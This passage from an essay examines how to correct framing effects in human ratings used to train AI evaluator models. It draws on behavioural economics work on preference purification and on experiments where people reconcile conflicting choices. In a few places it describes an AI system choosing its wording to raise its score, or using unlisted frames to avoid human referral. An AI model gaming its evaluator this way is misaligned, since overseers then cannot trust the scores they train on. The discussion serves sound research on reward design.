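Defenders of purification can avoid assuming a rational agent inside the person if they define rationality as coherence among the person's beliefs, intentions and preferences, rather than as having reached a preference through correct reasoning. A purified preference is then one that the person would have if their attitudes were coherent but otherwise as close as possible to their present ones.

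Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit, and knows that the choice is up to him. If he still intends to choose cake, his attitudes are incoherent. He could make them coherent with a single change, either by intending to choose fruit instead or by giving up his intention to stay healthy.

One way to break the tie is to treat preferences as evidence of what is good for a person and add other evidence, such as the common view that health is usually good for people. This makes sense if the aim is to measure Joe's welfare. It has a drawback for an evaluator model, because part of the score then comes from a general view about people rather than from the judge.

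Ruth's case is harder. Suppose she also believes that wording should not affect her choice. She could become coherent by changing her answer to the lives-saved wording, changing her answer to the deaths wording, or dropping that belief. Common beliefs about welfare don't favour either programme, since both save 200 people on average, but her other attitudes might. If she also opposes risky surgery whenever a reliable operation is available, and refuses to gamble with the hospital's budget, favouring the gamble might require her to change those views as well. The coherent version of Ruth closest to her actual views would then choose the sure programme.

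This is an advantage over invariance alone, because the designer can draw on everything else Ruth thinks. But the designer needs a way to count attitudes and weigh them, and Ruth's other attitudes may also depend on framing. Coherence can explain what a purified preference is without assuming an inner agent, but it doesn't guarantee that each person has only one such preference.

*A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli 2025) takes a similar position. On the theory it defends, people are well off to the extent that they get what they prefer on the basis of accurate information and careful judgment. Fumagalli rejects the more demanding version, based on what people would want with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. The conditions for an informed preference concern information and consistency. They don't depend on any particular psychological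 process, so they don't presuppose an inner agent.

Fumagalli disputes the objection that nobody can reconstruct such preferences, arguing that people are rarely so inconsistent that economists have nothing to work with. Economists can use the consistent part of a person's choices, ask factual questions to check understanding, or track eye movements to see which options the person looked at. They can also set limits on what something is worth to a person, as Bernheim does with the football tickets. Experimental evidence also suggests that people who notice a cycle in their preferences are often willing to revise it.

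These methods could help with many of the judgments an evaluator model has to predict. They help less with Ruth, because a range that includes both programmes doesn't tell the designer which one to score higher. People who would repair a cycle also might not want to repair a framing effect, so that question needs separate experiments.

In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) raises a different objection to purification. The standard theory of choice models people as if they had precise attitudes, but their attitudes are often fuzzy. If Ruth has only a vague idea of how much certainty is worth when lives are at stake, an exact score would attribute to her a view she doesn't hold, even if the corrected model is well informed and consistent.

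Abrahamson (2023), in *Permissible preference purification*, defends a position between the two camps. Economists need not abandon true preferences altogether in response to the critique of the inner rational agent, but they do have to find out why a particular choice depends on context, and that reason determines whether they may correct it. This position fits the cases above better than accepting or rejecting purification in general. A customer confused by energy tariffs and an administrator torn between two good reasons both give inconsistent answers, but only the customer has clearly made a mistake.

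### Four principles that conflict

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents the problem as an impossibility result, based on four axioms about how a person's choices relate to their welfare. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023), in *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*, give a formal version of them. Applied to an evaluator model, with its score in place of the person's welfare, the axioms are:

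- Normative individualism: the model may rank x above y only if the person chooses x over y in at least one frame, and must do so if the person chooses x over y in every frame.
- Choice context-independence: the person makes the same choices in every frame.
- Normative context-independence: the model gives the same ranking in every frame.
- Consumer sovereignty: in each frame, the model ranks the options as the person does in that frame.

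All four could hold if Ruth gave the same answer to both wordings. But her answers differ, so choice context-independence is false. Consumer sovereignty then conflicts with normative context-independence for the same reason that fidelity conflicts with invariance.

The axioms add individualism to that earlier conflict, which ties the corrected ranking to the person's own choices. Under individualism, if someone chooses the sure programme in both wordings, a designer may not declare them indifferent on the theory that every life should count equally. But Ruth chose each programme once, so individualism permits either ranking for her. Purification needs normative context-independence to get a single ranking, and even combined with individualism, that condition doesn't determine which ranking is right.

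*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* suggests in its conclusion that there may be no general strategy for inferring true preferences from inconsistent behaviour. This leaves open whether a correction can work in a particular case.

Giving up choice context-independence just means admitting that framing effects exist. The designer then has to give up something else as well, or leave some questions unanswered:

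| What the designer gives up | What the evaluator model does with Ruth's two answers |
|---|---|
| A score for questions where the frame matters | Leaves the two programmes unranked |
| Consumer sovereignty | Gives one ranking, which contradicts one of her answers |
| Normative context-independence | Predicts each answer, so its ranking changes with the wording |
| Normative individualism and consumer sovereignty | Ranks the programmes by some other standard, such as measured happiness |

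Bernheim and Rangel take the route in the first row, and purification is the route in the second. Robert Sugden, a critic of the inner agent, gives up normative context-independence. He thinks economists should protect people's opportunities to choose and treat them as responsible for their choices, including inconsistent ones. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev object that this makes it hard to distinguish a baker who puts her nicest desserts at the front from a supermarket that uses scent to change shoppers' moods. It would be just as hard to say when an AI system's favourable description of its own plan becomes manipulation.

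If we give up individualism, a correction no longer depends on Ruth's choices. Kahneman argued in 1999 that governments should pursue policies that give people more good experiences even if those people don't describe themselves as happier. A model could score hospital plans this way, and its scores might be useful, but it would no longer be a model of Ruth's judgment.

In *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026) want to keep individualism and propose a weaker form of consumer sovereignty, under which a choice has authority only if the person knows about any irrelevant features that influenced it. Ruth's answers would fail this test if she didn't realise the wording had influenced her. But knowing is not always enough, since someone with an addiction may know what drives their choices and still wish they could choose differently.

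*The view from Manywhere* (Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, 2023) locates authority in a person's ability to confront their own conflicting judgments. The designer's task then shifts from working out Ruth's true preference to making her aware of what influences her. Of the proposals so far, this gives Ruth the largest role in deciding which answer to keep. But she would still have to compare her judgments in some context, and she might not reach a conclusion.

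### Framing effects that reflect good reasons

The case for correcting Ruth is weaker still if the frame gave her a good reason to change her answer. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in 2006 that a speaker's choice between logically equivalent descriptions can carry information. If a colleague tells Ruth that 10% of patients die after a treatment, rather than that 90% survive, she may reasonably suspect that the colleague thinks 10% is a lot. A correction that makes the model of her judgment ignore the wording also removes this inference.

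If the colleague's opinion is relevant, the designer can state it as a separate fact and still remove the effect of the wording. The inference is also less reasonable when an AI system writes the description to get a high score, because the system may choose its words only to raise the score. An accurate model of someone who trusts a speaker's choice of words would give the system's wording the same weight.

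The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends some framing effects on different grounds. He argues that frames can bring out different reasons that are all real. In descriptions of the plan to move elderly patients from hospital wards to their own homes, the word "independence" draws Ruth's attention to the dignity of living at home, while "without supervision" makes her think about who will help a patient who falls. She may know all the facts in both cases and still change her judgment because she is responding to a different reason each time.

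In this case, the designer can't correct the model by adding a missing fact to the description. Always using the "independence" wording leaves out the weight Ruth gives to safety when she thinks about falls, and always using the other wording leaves out the weight she gives to dignity. Averaging the two scores keeps some of both, but the designer has then decided how to balance dignity against safety, which is the judgment Ruth was supposed to make.

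## Whether people endorse the correction when shown both frames

The designer can show Ruth both frames and let her decide, instead of balancing dignity against safety for her. A correction is easiest to defend if the person whose judgment is corrected accepts it, and Ruth's answer after comparing the frames is her reflective judgment.

### The confrontation procedure

For the disease problem, the procedure would have five steps:

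1. Ruth answers in each frame, with enough time or other questions in between that she doesn't just repeat herself.
2. If her answers conflict, she sees both descriptions and both answers on one screen.
3. She reads an argument for giving the same answer twice (the same people live and die in both versions) and one for keeping both answers (each wording may have brought out a reason she cares about).
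4. She can change either answer, both or neither.
5. The designer records which answer survived, and why.

If Ruth now chooses the same programme in both wordings, whether the sure one or the gamble, the designer has her support for scoring that programme higher. If she keeps her two different answers, she may be rejecting the correction, but she may also be tired, confused or indifferent.

A well-known precedent is Leonard Savage's response to the puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais gave him in 1952. Savage's theory of rational choice included the sure-thing principle, which says that an outcome you would get whichever option you choose should not affect your choice. In the version of the puzzle above, both options in the first pair include an 89% chance of $500,000, and removing it from both leaves the second pair. Savage's initial choices broke his principle. After thinking about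 it, he changed his choice and concluded that he had corrected an error.

### Arguments that persuade in both directions

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would do the same in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). They gave 29 people a version of the puzzle with hypothetical prizes, showed them an argument against the choices they had made, and let them choose again. The most common pattern was still to break the principle.

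A sample of 29 is too small to settle much, but *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) points to larger recent experiments that reached the same conclusion. One of these paid 147 people according to their choices. At first, 60 of them broke the principle and 87 followed it. The 60 then read an argument for following it, and 32 (53%) switched to following it. The 87 read a defence of breaking it, and 33 (38%) switched to breaking it. The number who broke the principle therefore rose from 60 to 61.

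If the researchers had argued only with the people who broke the principle, they would have found that a small majority came to accept it. A designer who shows the conflict only to people like Ruth, whose answers depend on the frame, risks the same mistake, because people who gave consistent answers might also change their minds after hearing the other side.

The arguments changed which violations people made. At first, the two ways of breaking the principle were about equally common. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violations followed the pattern that Allais had defended as reasonable. People seem to have dropped violations that nobody had defended and kept or adopted those backed by an argument.

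### Whether the two versions should be treated alike

Calling something a framing effect assumes that people would agree the two versions are equivalent. In *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, participants answered several framing problems, including the disease problem, then compared the two versions of a problem and said whether they should be treated the same. Deborah Frisch asked people the same question in her 1993 article *Reasons for Framing Effects*. If someone understands both versions and says they differ in a way that matters, then by their own standards the difference is not just a frame, and there may be nothing to correct.

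*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) studied this question as part of a confrontation procedure. 596 Cornell students made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, with the same investments presented in seven ways. For example, 25% chose one option when the screen showed two stages of chance, but 43% chose it when the screen showed only the final odds.

Students whose answers conflicted saw both on one screen and said whether the situations differed enough to justify different choices. Those who thought the choices should match could apply either answer to both versions. They could also change their minds and keep both answers, or swap them. As a check, the students went through the same steps for some pairs of answers that already agreed.

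A group of 237 students repeated the experiment two to four weeks later. Over both sessions, they made their answers agree in 46.0% of the conflicts and changed only 1.9% of the pairs that already agreed. The share of possible conflicts that occurred fell from 22.4% at the start to 8.4% by the end of the second session. The exception was a rule about ignoring alternatives that are no longer available, for which the share stayed at about 14%.

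When students revised an answer, 45.7% of the time they said they had made a mistake at first, and 38.4% of the time they said answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both as endorsing the rule, but only the first reason suggests that the revised answer is what the student had thought all along. When students kept conflicting answers, they most often said that the situations really were different (56.8%). In another 24.9% of cases, they said they considered some of the options equally good.

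The revisions did not clearly favour caution or risk. One analysis found no systematic change in the students' attitude to risk, but a simpler count found a slight shift towards riskier choices.

In the disease problem, the direction of revision could decide which programme has more support. By the earlier estimate, 28% of the 1981 students always choose the gamble, 22% always choose the sure programme and 50% switch. If 46% of the switchers revised one of their answers and nobody else changed their mind, another 23% of all students would settle on one programme and the remaining 27% would keep both answers. Support for the gamble could then range from 28% to 51%, and support for the sure programme from 22% to 45%. The gamble would stay ahead only if more than about 37% of those who revised chose it.

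### Changing the choice or dropping the rule

People can also resolve a conflict by giving up the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, gave 110 people, mostly undergraduates, this option. Participants first decided whether each of six standard rules of rational choice should make choices for them. They then chose between lotteries that tend to make people break these rules. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had picked and their choices, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither. Their decisions at every stage could affect what they earned.

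To measure how readily people accept any rule an experimenter offers, the researchers included the opposite of each rule. For example, one opposite rule was that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A. On average, about 85% of participants picked a standard rule to follow, and about 10% picked an opposite. Those who had picked a rule broke it about as often as those who had not.

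In a follow-up with 500 people online, Nielsen and Rehbeck tested only the independence rule, which is closely related to the sure-thing principle. It says that mixing the same third lottery into two options, in the same proportion, should not change which one a person prefers. Participants resolved the conflicts as follows:

| Rule the person had picked and then broken | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
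|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard rules, laboratory | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Their opposites, laboratory | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude from the laboratory results that people often regard their violations as mistakes. The online results are much less favourable, because people changed their choices to fit independence and its opposite, an absurd rule, at the same rate, 31%. The figure for independence alone is therefore not good evidence that people endorse it.

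Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data, adjusting for some people contributing many conflicts and some rules having more questions than others. People revised their choices to fit a standard rule significantly more often than to fit its opposite for only two of the six rules. One was transitivity, under which someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The other was that adding a third option should not change which of the original two a person prefers.

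They then tested the rule about a third option on 451 new people online. On average, participants who had picked the rule and broken it revised 21% of their violations to fit it, compared with 7% for its opposite. In the laboratory data, the figures were 71% and 17%. The online difference was in the same direction but much smaller, and most violations did not lead to a revised choice.

Bayle and colleagues suggest that people who break independence are rejecting it, which seems too strong. Someone who has thought about independence and rejected it has no obvious reason to treat it the same as its opposite, as the online participants did. Confusion would explain this better, and Bayle and colleagues also suggest that the more complicated rules may be too hard for people to apply. The two wordings of the disease problem are easier to compare than mixtures of lotteries, so people might revise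 their choices more readily there, but these experiments do not test that.

### What a revision can justify

Some people may revise only to avoid looking inconsistent. The 1.9% figure from the Cornell experiment shows that people don't change their answers merely because someone asks about them, but those pairs already agreed, so the students had no inconsistency to be embarrassed about. The opposite rules are a better test, because people who had picked one also faced a conflict between the rule and their choices. In the laboratory, they changed their choices to fit the rule 20% of the time. If that figure reflects a general pressure to follow rules, the same pressure could account for a good part of the 47% for standard rules. This comparison is rough, because few people picked an opposite rule and those who did may have been unusual.

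People can be wrong about their own reasons, so asking them why they revised doesn't establish why they did. Wu's annotators, for example, defended choices they had never made. Students in the Cornell experiment attributed only about 1% of the revisions to trying to please the experimenters, but they could have been mistaken too.

Keeping both answers is also hard to interpret. In one version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, participants had to pay $1 to make a choice themselves instead of leaving it to a rule. They left 33% of conflicts unresolved at their first chance to revise and 65% at their last, probably because they were tired. A designer who treated every unresolved conflict as a deliberate rejection of the correction would overstate how many people reject it.

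Asking people to reconcile their answers introduces another frame. Ruth might respond differently to "Should your answers be the same?" than to "Does each answer reflect something you care about?" The order of the two descriptions might also matter. Benjamin and colleagues randomised the order, which prevents one order from biasing the group's results but does not remove its effect on any one person.

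The experiment's overall design may also matter. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) distinguishes experiments that ask people to endorse an abstract rule before showing them where their choices conflict with it from experiments that show them the conflicts directly. *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes* adapts Nielsen and Rehbeck's procedure to test whether people regard different choices as mistakes when the display makes it clearer how the lotteries' outcomes are related.

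Reflecting twice can also lead the same person to different answers. Among the Cornell students who faced the same amounts of money in both sessions, reflection raised the share of answers that matched between sessions from 72.5% of first answers to 77.7% of final answers, so more than a fifth of final answers still differed. The median number of conflicts per student fell from 6 to 2 during the first session, so much of the revision may have made answers consistent within a session without bringing them closer to a lasting preference.

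A designer can measure part of this problem by randomly varying the order of the descriptions and arguments. Suppose that, after reflection, 60% of people who saw the wording about deaths last choose the gamble, compared with 40% of those who saw the wording about lives saved last. Reflection would then have reduced the framing effect from 50 points to 20, and the designer would still have to choose an order. If both groups chose the gamble at about the same rate, the reflective judgment would be a much better target for an evaluator model.

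### Training a model on reflective judgments

Ordinary feedback lacks the information such a model needs. Suppose Ruth and two colleagues give the same pair of conflicting answers. After seeing both versions, Ruth settles on the sure programme, one colleague settles on the gamble, and the other keeps both answers. Their first answers are identical, so a model trained only on those answers cannot tell the three apart.

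The same is true of whole groups. If only switchers change their minds, support for the gamble after reflection could be anywhere from 28% to 78%. If consistent people can change their minds too, as many did in the experiment with 147 people, the range is 0% to 100%. Collecting more first answers would not narrow either range.

A developer would therefore need examples of people reconsidering their answers. Each record should include:

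- the facts, both descriptions, and the person's first answer to each;
- the order of the questions and the time between them;
- the exact wording of the reconciling question and of any arguments;
- the final answers, including the option of keeping both, and the reason given.

The procedure should also include some people whose answers already agree, and some people should repeat it weeks later. The retests that Ghafouri and colleagues propose for annotators could identify the conflicts, which the developer would then have to show to the annotators.

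Collecting reflective answers need not be prohibitively expensive. Benjamin and colleagues paid $40.25 for a session with 37 investment choices and the chance to reconsider them. That is about $1.09 per choice, compared with $0.50 per annotation in Ghafouri and colleagues' example. A developer could collect first answers from many people and reflective answers from a smaller sample, then train the model to predict the reflective answers from the first ones.

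The sample would have to cover many kinds of question, because people don't resolve every conflict in the same way. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 79% of conflicts when the rule was to choose the same way each time a question came up, but in only 29% when it was to choose lotteries with better chances of larger prizes. A model trained on one kind of conflict could be badly wrong about another.

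Running the procedure on digital twins instead of people would save money, but it could replace human reflection with the tendency to yield to pressure that Dutta and Moharir found in language models.

The developer should test the model on reflective answers that were not in its training data, and should not expect it to predict each person's answers perfectly. Even the Cornell students' final answers from the first session would have predicted only 77.7% of their final answers in the second, when the amounts of money were the same.

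## Who chooses the correction

A developer who trains on reflective judgments still has to decide who words the question asking people to reconcile their conflicting answers, and what to do when people keep both. Every other correction involves similar decisions, though they are hard to see in the finished model. In the disease problem, these decisions can determine which programme ranks higher.

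### Decisions inside a working correction

Horter and colleagues describe in detail how they built their method, which gives less weight to labels that a language model considers biased. It required at least six decisions:

| Decision | How they made it |
|---|---|
| Which biases to correct | They used two existing datasets covering 8 and 30 biases, and dropped stereotyping from the second because they class it as a social bias |
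| Which answer counts as unbiased | They used the answer key in one dataset and the option with the lowest bias score in the other |
| Which answer counts as biased | In the smaller dataset, a language model picked the option that best fitted each bias |
| Who detects bias | They used ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking for the smaller dataset and a small Mistral model for the larger one |
| Whether the detector points the right way | They checked it on 20 labelled examples per bias in the larger dataset |
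| How much suspected bias is too much | They chose the threshold that best separated answers already marked as correct or biased |

Most of these decisions are technical when a question has a right answer, but for a framing effect, the labels on the 20 examples could determine the whole result. Suppose a detector treats the gamble as the more biased answer in both wordings of the disease problem, perhaps because it looks reckless. If most of the labels agree with the detector, the method discards nearly every choice of the gamble, and support for it falls to about 0%. If most disagree and the designer reverses the detector, support rises to about 100%. Even if 60% of experts considered the gamble the more biased answer, and a different expert labelled each example, there would be a 13% chance that most of the 20 labels marked the other answer as more biased.

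Someone also has to decide which descriptions are equivalent. *RewardExplainer* (2026) leaves this to GPT-4o, which rewrites a response to show a particular bias while keeping its quality as far as possible. A second call to GPT-4o checks the result. If the model tends to overlook some change in meaning, the check may well miss it too.

Sorting annotators' answers also takes judgment, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, and interpreting constructed preferences with caution. To tell the two apart, they ask whether the content offers any plausible basis for a preference. Someone who can't imagine why a certain phrase would matter to Ruth might therefore discard an answer that someone else would keep. Such exclusions can have large effects, since removing inconsistent annotators flipped 18.6% of majority verdicts in their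 analysis.

### What the raters are there to do

Whether a developer may overrule raters depends on why it consulted them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to judge. They can provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, meaning their decision counts because of who they are, as a jury's does.

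If raters provide evidence about facts, designers can overrule raters they disagree with and correct for known errors, as they would with a faulty thermometer. If raters provide evidence about what a community thinks, removing a framing effect may remove part of what the designers wanted to measure. If raters have the authority to decide, a correction overrides their decision.

The instructions often don't make the role clear. Coyne notes that "Which best fits company policy?" suggests the first role, while asking whether a system should be able to produce an output suggests the third. Under many instructions, raters just judge whether a reply is helpful or harmful, and they have to guess whose standard to apply.

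AI developers have differed on this too. In a 2022 paper that Coyne quotes, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they used agreement with their own labels to select raters. Anthropic's researchers wrote that year that they mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. These statements cover whose standard raters should apply, but not what to do when a rater's answer depends on the wording. They are also four years old and may not describe current practice.

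According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), the industry usually corrects biased data by collecting more comparisons and using people and machines to discard those that show "undesirable biases". But someone has to decide which biases are undesirable. In open datasets, for example, annotators choose the longer response 56% to 63% of the time, and some of those choices may reflect a reasonable preference for more detail.

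### Whether a well-documented bias is enough

Horter and colleagues admit that they risk "paternalism when we allow an LLM to determine truth despite explicit feedback". They respond that they reinterpret feedback only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that people tend to accept a language model's answers with little questioning, so developers should not pass human biases on to the model without thinking.

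This works well for the problem about a person's job and activist group, where one answer is mathematically impossible. It works less well for the disease problem. Few biases are better documented, which can justify looking for a correction, but the experiments don't show which of the two answers to reject, so they don't show which correction to use.

Users might accept a corrected model's answers as uncritically as those of an uncorrected one. If many hospitals relied on the same corrected model, they would all receive its designer's answer to a question on which people disagree.

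### Letting the judge decide

Ruth seems the natural person to choose the correction, since the model is supposed to represent her judgment. This fits Thaler and Sunstein's "as judged by themselves" standard, under which, as Sugden points out, the person being influenced is the judge rather than the planner.

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, distinguishes three kinds of case. In some, people already know what they want, like a heart patient who is glad of text messages reminding him to take his medication. In others, they want help with self-control, like a smoker who wants to quit. In the third kind, which is harder, people's preferences depend on the default. Mary's health insurer automatically enrols her in a cheap plan with limited cover, and she prefers it, but she would have preferred an expensive plan with better cover if that had been the default.

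Sunstein concedes that the standard does not determine which default the planner should choose for Mary, though it can rule out a plan that she would dislike once she had it. He suggests choosing between the remaining plans by studying people's welfare directly or by looking at what informed people pick when they must choose actively.

Sugden replies that if a person's judgment of what makes them better off depends on the context, it can't determine the context in which they should choose. Ruth's choice of correction could likewise change with the wording. Sunstein's suggestion about active choices doesn't help much either, because the students in the original experiment already made active choices with the numbers in front of them.

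Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, asks whether economists can still defer to people whose choices are inconsistent. She argues that appealing to latent preferences leads to a dilemma. If people actually have these preferences, then every inconsistency is a case of someone acting against their own better judgment, which is implausible because people who make the Allais choices don't seem weak-willed. If people would have them only under ideal conditions, the preferences may have little bearing on what those people want now. For example, someone who knew all publicly available information might have no wish to read or learn, but that is no reason to take away her books.

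Thoma's solution starts from people's desires about features of their options, such as certainty or the chance to save everyone. People combine these desires when they choose, but the desires may be too vague to support only one ranking. If Ruth understands both descriptions, each of her answers may be a permissible way of combining what she wants. Thoma therefore defends Bernheim and Rangel's approach of leaving such options unranked. Even if a perfectly rational Ruth would settle on one programme to avoid exploitation, her choice might be arbitrary, and the designer could not claim that the real Ruth had made it.

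This seems the best account of what a designer can attribute to Ruth, but it doesn't give a score when training requires one. Thoma also questions whether economists should correct for factual mistakes. If they defer to people who are wrong about what is good for them, it is not obvious why they should stop deferring when people are wrong about how to get what they want. A designer could partly address this by asking Ruth in advance whether the model should correct her misreadings.

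Ruth may also fail to notice how wording affects her, and may favour whichever correction makes her look most consistent. If the evaluator model represents thousands of past annotators, the designer may not be able to ask them to choose.

### Experts, language models and developers

Experts on bias can detect some errors that Ruth can't. Bernheim distinguishes direct judgments about what people want for its own sake from indirect judgments about how to get it. He argues that behavioural economics has found faults only in the indirect kind. On this view, an expert can show that Ruth misread "200 people will be saved", but has no special knowledge of how much certainty should matter to her. Experts may also have a professional interest in finding the biases they study. Their typical mistake would be to treat any departure from a favoured theory of rationality as an error.

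A language model can check every label at little cost. In Horter and colleagues' experiments, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking identified the more biased answer in 98.0% of pairs in the smaller dataset, and the small Mistral model did so in 82.2% of pairs in the larger one. The weights still did more good than harm when the researchers added enough noise to lower the Mistral model's accuracy to 57%. But all these figures depend on an answer key, which the disease problem lacks.

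Language models also favor certain styles. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and language models used as evaluators preferred structured responses 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1% of the time. A detector with similar preferences might misclassify a person's preference for short, plain answers as a bias. The detector has no career at stake, but a company may use related models as the detector and as the system under evaluation, so the two could miss the same errors. The detector's mistakes would also affect far more labels than a single expert's would.

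The developer knows how the score will affect training, can repair a faulty correction quickly, and is responsible for the result. But it has no special insight into what Ruth values, and it has an obvious incentive to choose a correction that makes its own system look good. In the earlier hospital example, slightly changing the weight given to each wording would let the developer pick the winner. Fixing the weights before seeing any results would reduce this temptation.

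Coyne warns that developers can appear to hand responsibility to raters while keeping control themselves. A developer would be doing this if it chose the correction itself and still described the result as "human preference".

### The people affected and fair process

Patients have a strong claim to a say because they live with the outcome of a hospital plan. They know things about hospital care that Ruth may not, but they may not know how a correction works. Their interests also differ, so a majority could choose a rule that suits most patients at the expense of a few. According to Coyne, a group of ordinary people can acquire authority if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions. A handful of patients selected by the developer would not be such a sample.

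Gabriel (2020) notes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that aligning AI with what people would want if they were rational and informed means applying "a corrective lens or filter" to their observed preferences. Because people reasonably disagree about values, he thinks the main task is to find fair principles rather than to identify the true moral theory. He discusses three ways to find such principles, each of which could also apply to corrections for framing.

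One approach is to look for principles that people can accept for different reasons. Most people would probably agree that a model should not copy a misreading of the numbers, so this approach could settle factual corrections. It is less likely to produce agreement on whether certainty matters more than a chance of saving everyone.

Another way to choose the correction is to use the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own position in society. Someone who didn't know whether they were the developer or a patient would have little reason to accept a correction that favours the developer. But the veil does not settle the disease problem. If each of the 600 people is equally likely to be among the 200 survivors, everyone has a one-third chance of survival under both the sure programme and the gamble.

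The third approach is to combine people's views, for instance by voting. This can give a decision legitimacy even when no answer is clearly correct. Gabriel also wants the process to give no party an arbitrary advantage, include everyone willing to cooperate, and allow for the possibility that most people are morally wrong. That last possibility is a good reason to review a correction regularly.

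Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate parts and deciding the raters' role in each. The same approach seems sensible for corrections. Experts could identify misreadings, Ruth could resolve her own conflicts where she can, and a representative group could choose the rule for conflicts she leaves unresolved. The language model would only flag possible problems, and the developer would carry out and publish the decisions.

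### When the choice of correction is framed too

Whoever chooses a correction has to read a description of it. "Ignore misleading wording" and "overrule the judge" could describe the same rule, but the first sounds much more attractive. Sunstein's own evidence shows how easily this problem arises. He asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue with self-control, and 70% said they did. Sugden objects that the question began with "Many people believe", which is a classic nudge.

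Voting doesn't solve the problem, because people first have to decide who can vote and how. Gabriel acknowledges this risk of a regress but thinks public discussion could still help people compare the proposals.

The harm from the regress depends partly on how votes are turned into a score. Suppose people vote on whether the evaluator model should use the lives-saved wording, which gives the gamble 28%, or the lives-lost wording, which gives it 78%. Suppose also that describing the ballot differently shifts 20% of the voters. If the score mixes the two results in proportion to the votes, it changes by 20% of 50 points, or 10 points. If people also vote on how to describe the ballot, and that vote is equally sensitive to wording and mixed in the same way, the effect falls to 2 points. But if the majority's choice alone sets the score, a change from 40% to 60% support for the lives-lost wording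 moves the score the full 50 points.

Mixing therefore makes the regress less damaging, as long as framing sways only a minority of voters at each stage. But someone still has to choose the mixing rule, and its result is a weighted average over frames, which has the drawbacks described earlier.

### Partial remedies

A developer can test a proposed correction by describing it differently to different groups. One group might read that it protects judges from misleading wording, and another that it replaces some of the judges' answers. The developer would adopt it only if a majority supported it under both descriptions. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 3 points, so 55% support in both would be fairly convincing evidence of majority support.

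The drawback is that every correction might fail. The developer would then need a default, and if that default is the uncorrected score, the AI system can still exploit wording. Someone who prefers the default could also keep adding unfavourable descriptions until every alternative failed.

Publishing corrected and uncorrected scores together would show the effect of the correction. A report on the disease problem could give 28% and 78% for the two wordings, then 56% for consistent choosers, and explain who decided to count only those choosers. Readers would see how much the answer depends on the frame, as they do with Bernheim's price range for the football tickets. This would help people who audit or use the scores, but it wouldn't protect the training process.

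The developer can also refer a case to people when the corrected and uncorrected scores favour different options. If this happened in 5% of a million comparisons, the 50,000 referrals would cost about $54,500 at the $1.09 per choice that Benjamin and colleagues paid for reflective answers. The reviewers should see both frames, in descriptions that the AI system under evaluation did not write.

A system could still learn to avoid referral by using an unlisted frame that raises both scores, so the developer should also refer a random sample of cases where the scores agree. Checking 1% of the other 950,000 comparisons would add about $10,400 to the cost.

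Some reviewers will keep both of their conflicting answers, as many participants did in the experiments on reflection. The developer can leave those comparisons out of training. If it needs a score for them anyway, it should record who chose the rule that produced the score, so that nobody mistakes that choice for Ruth's.
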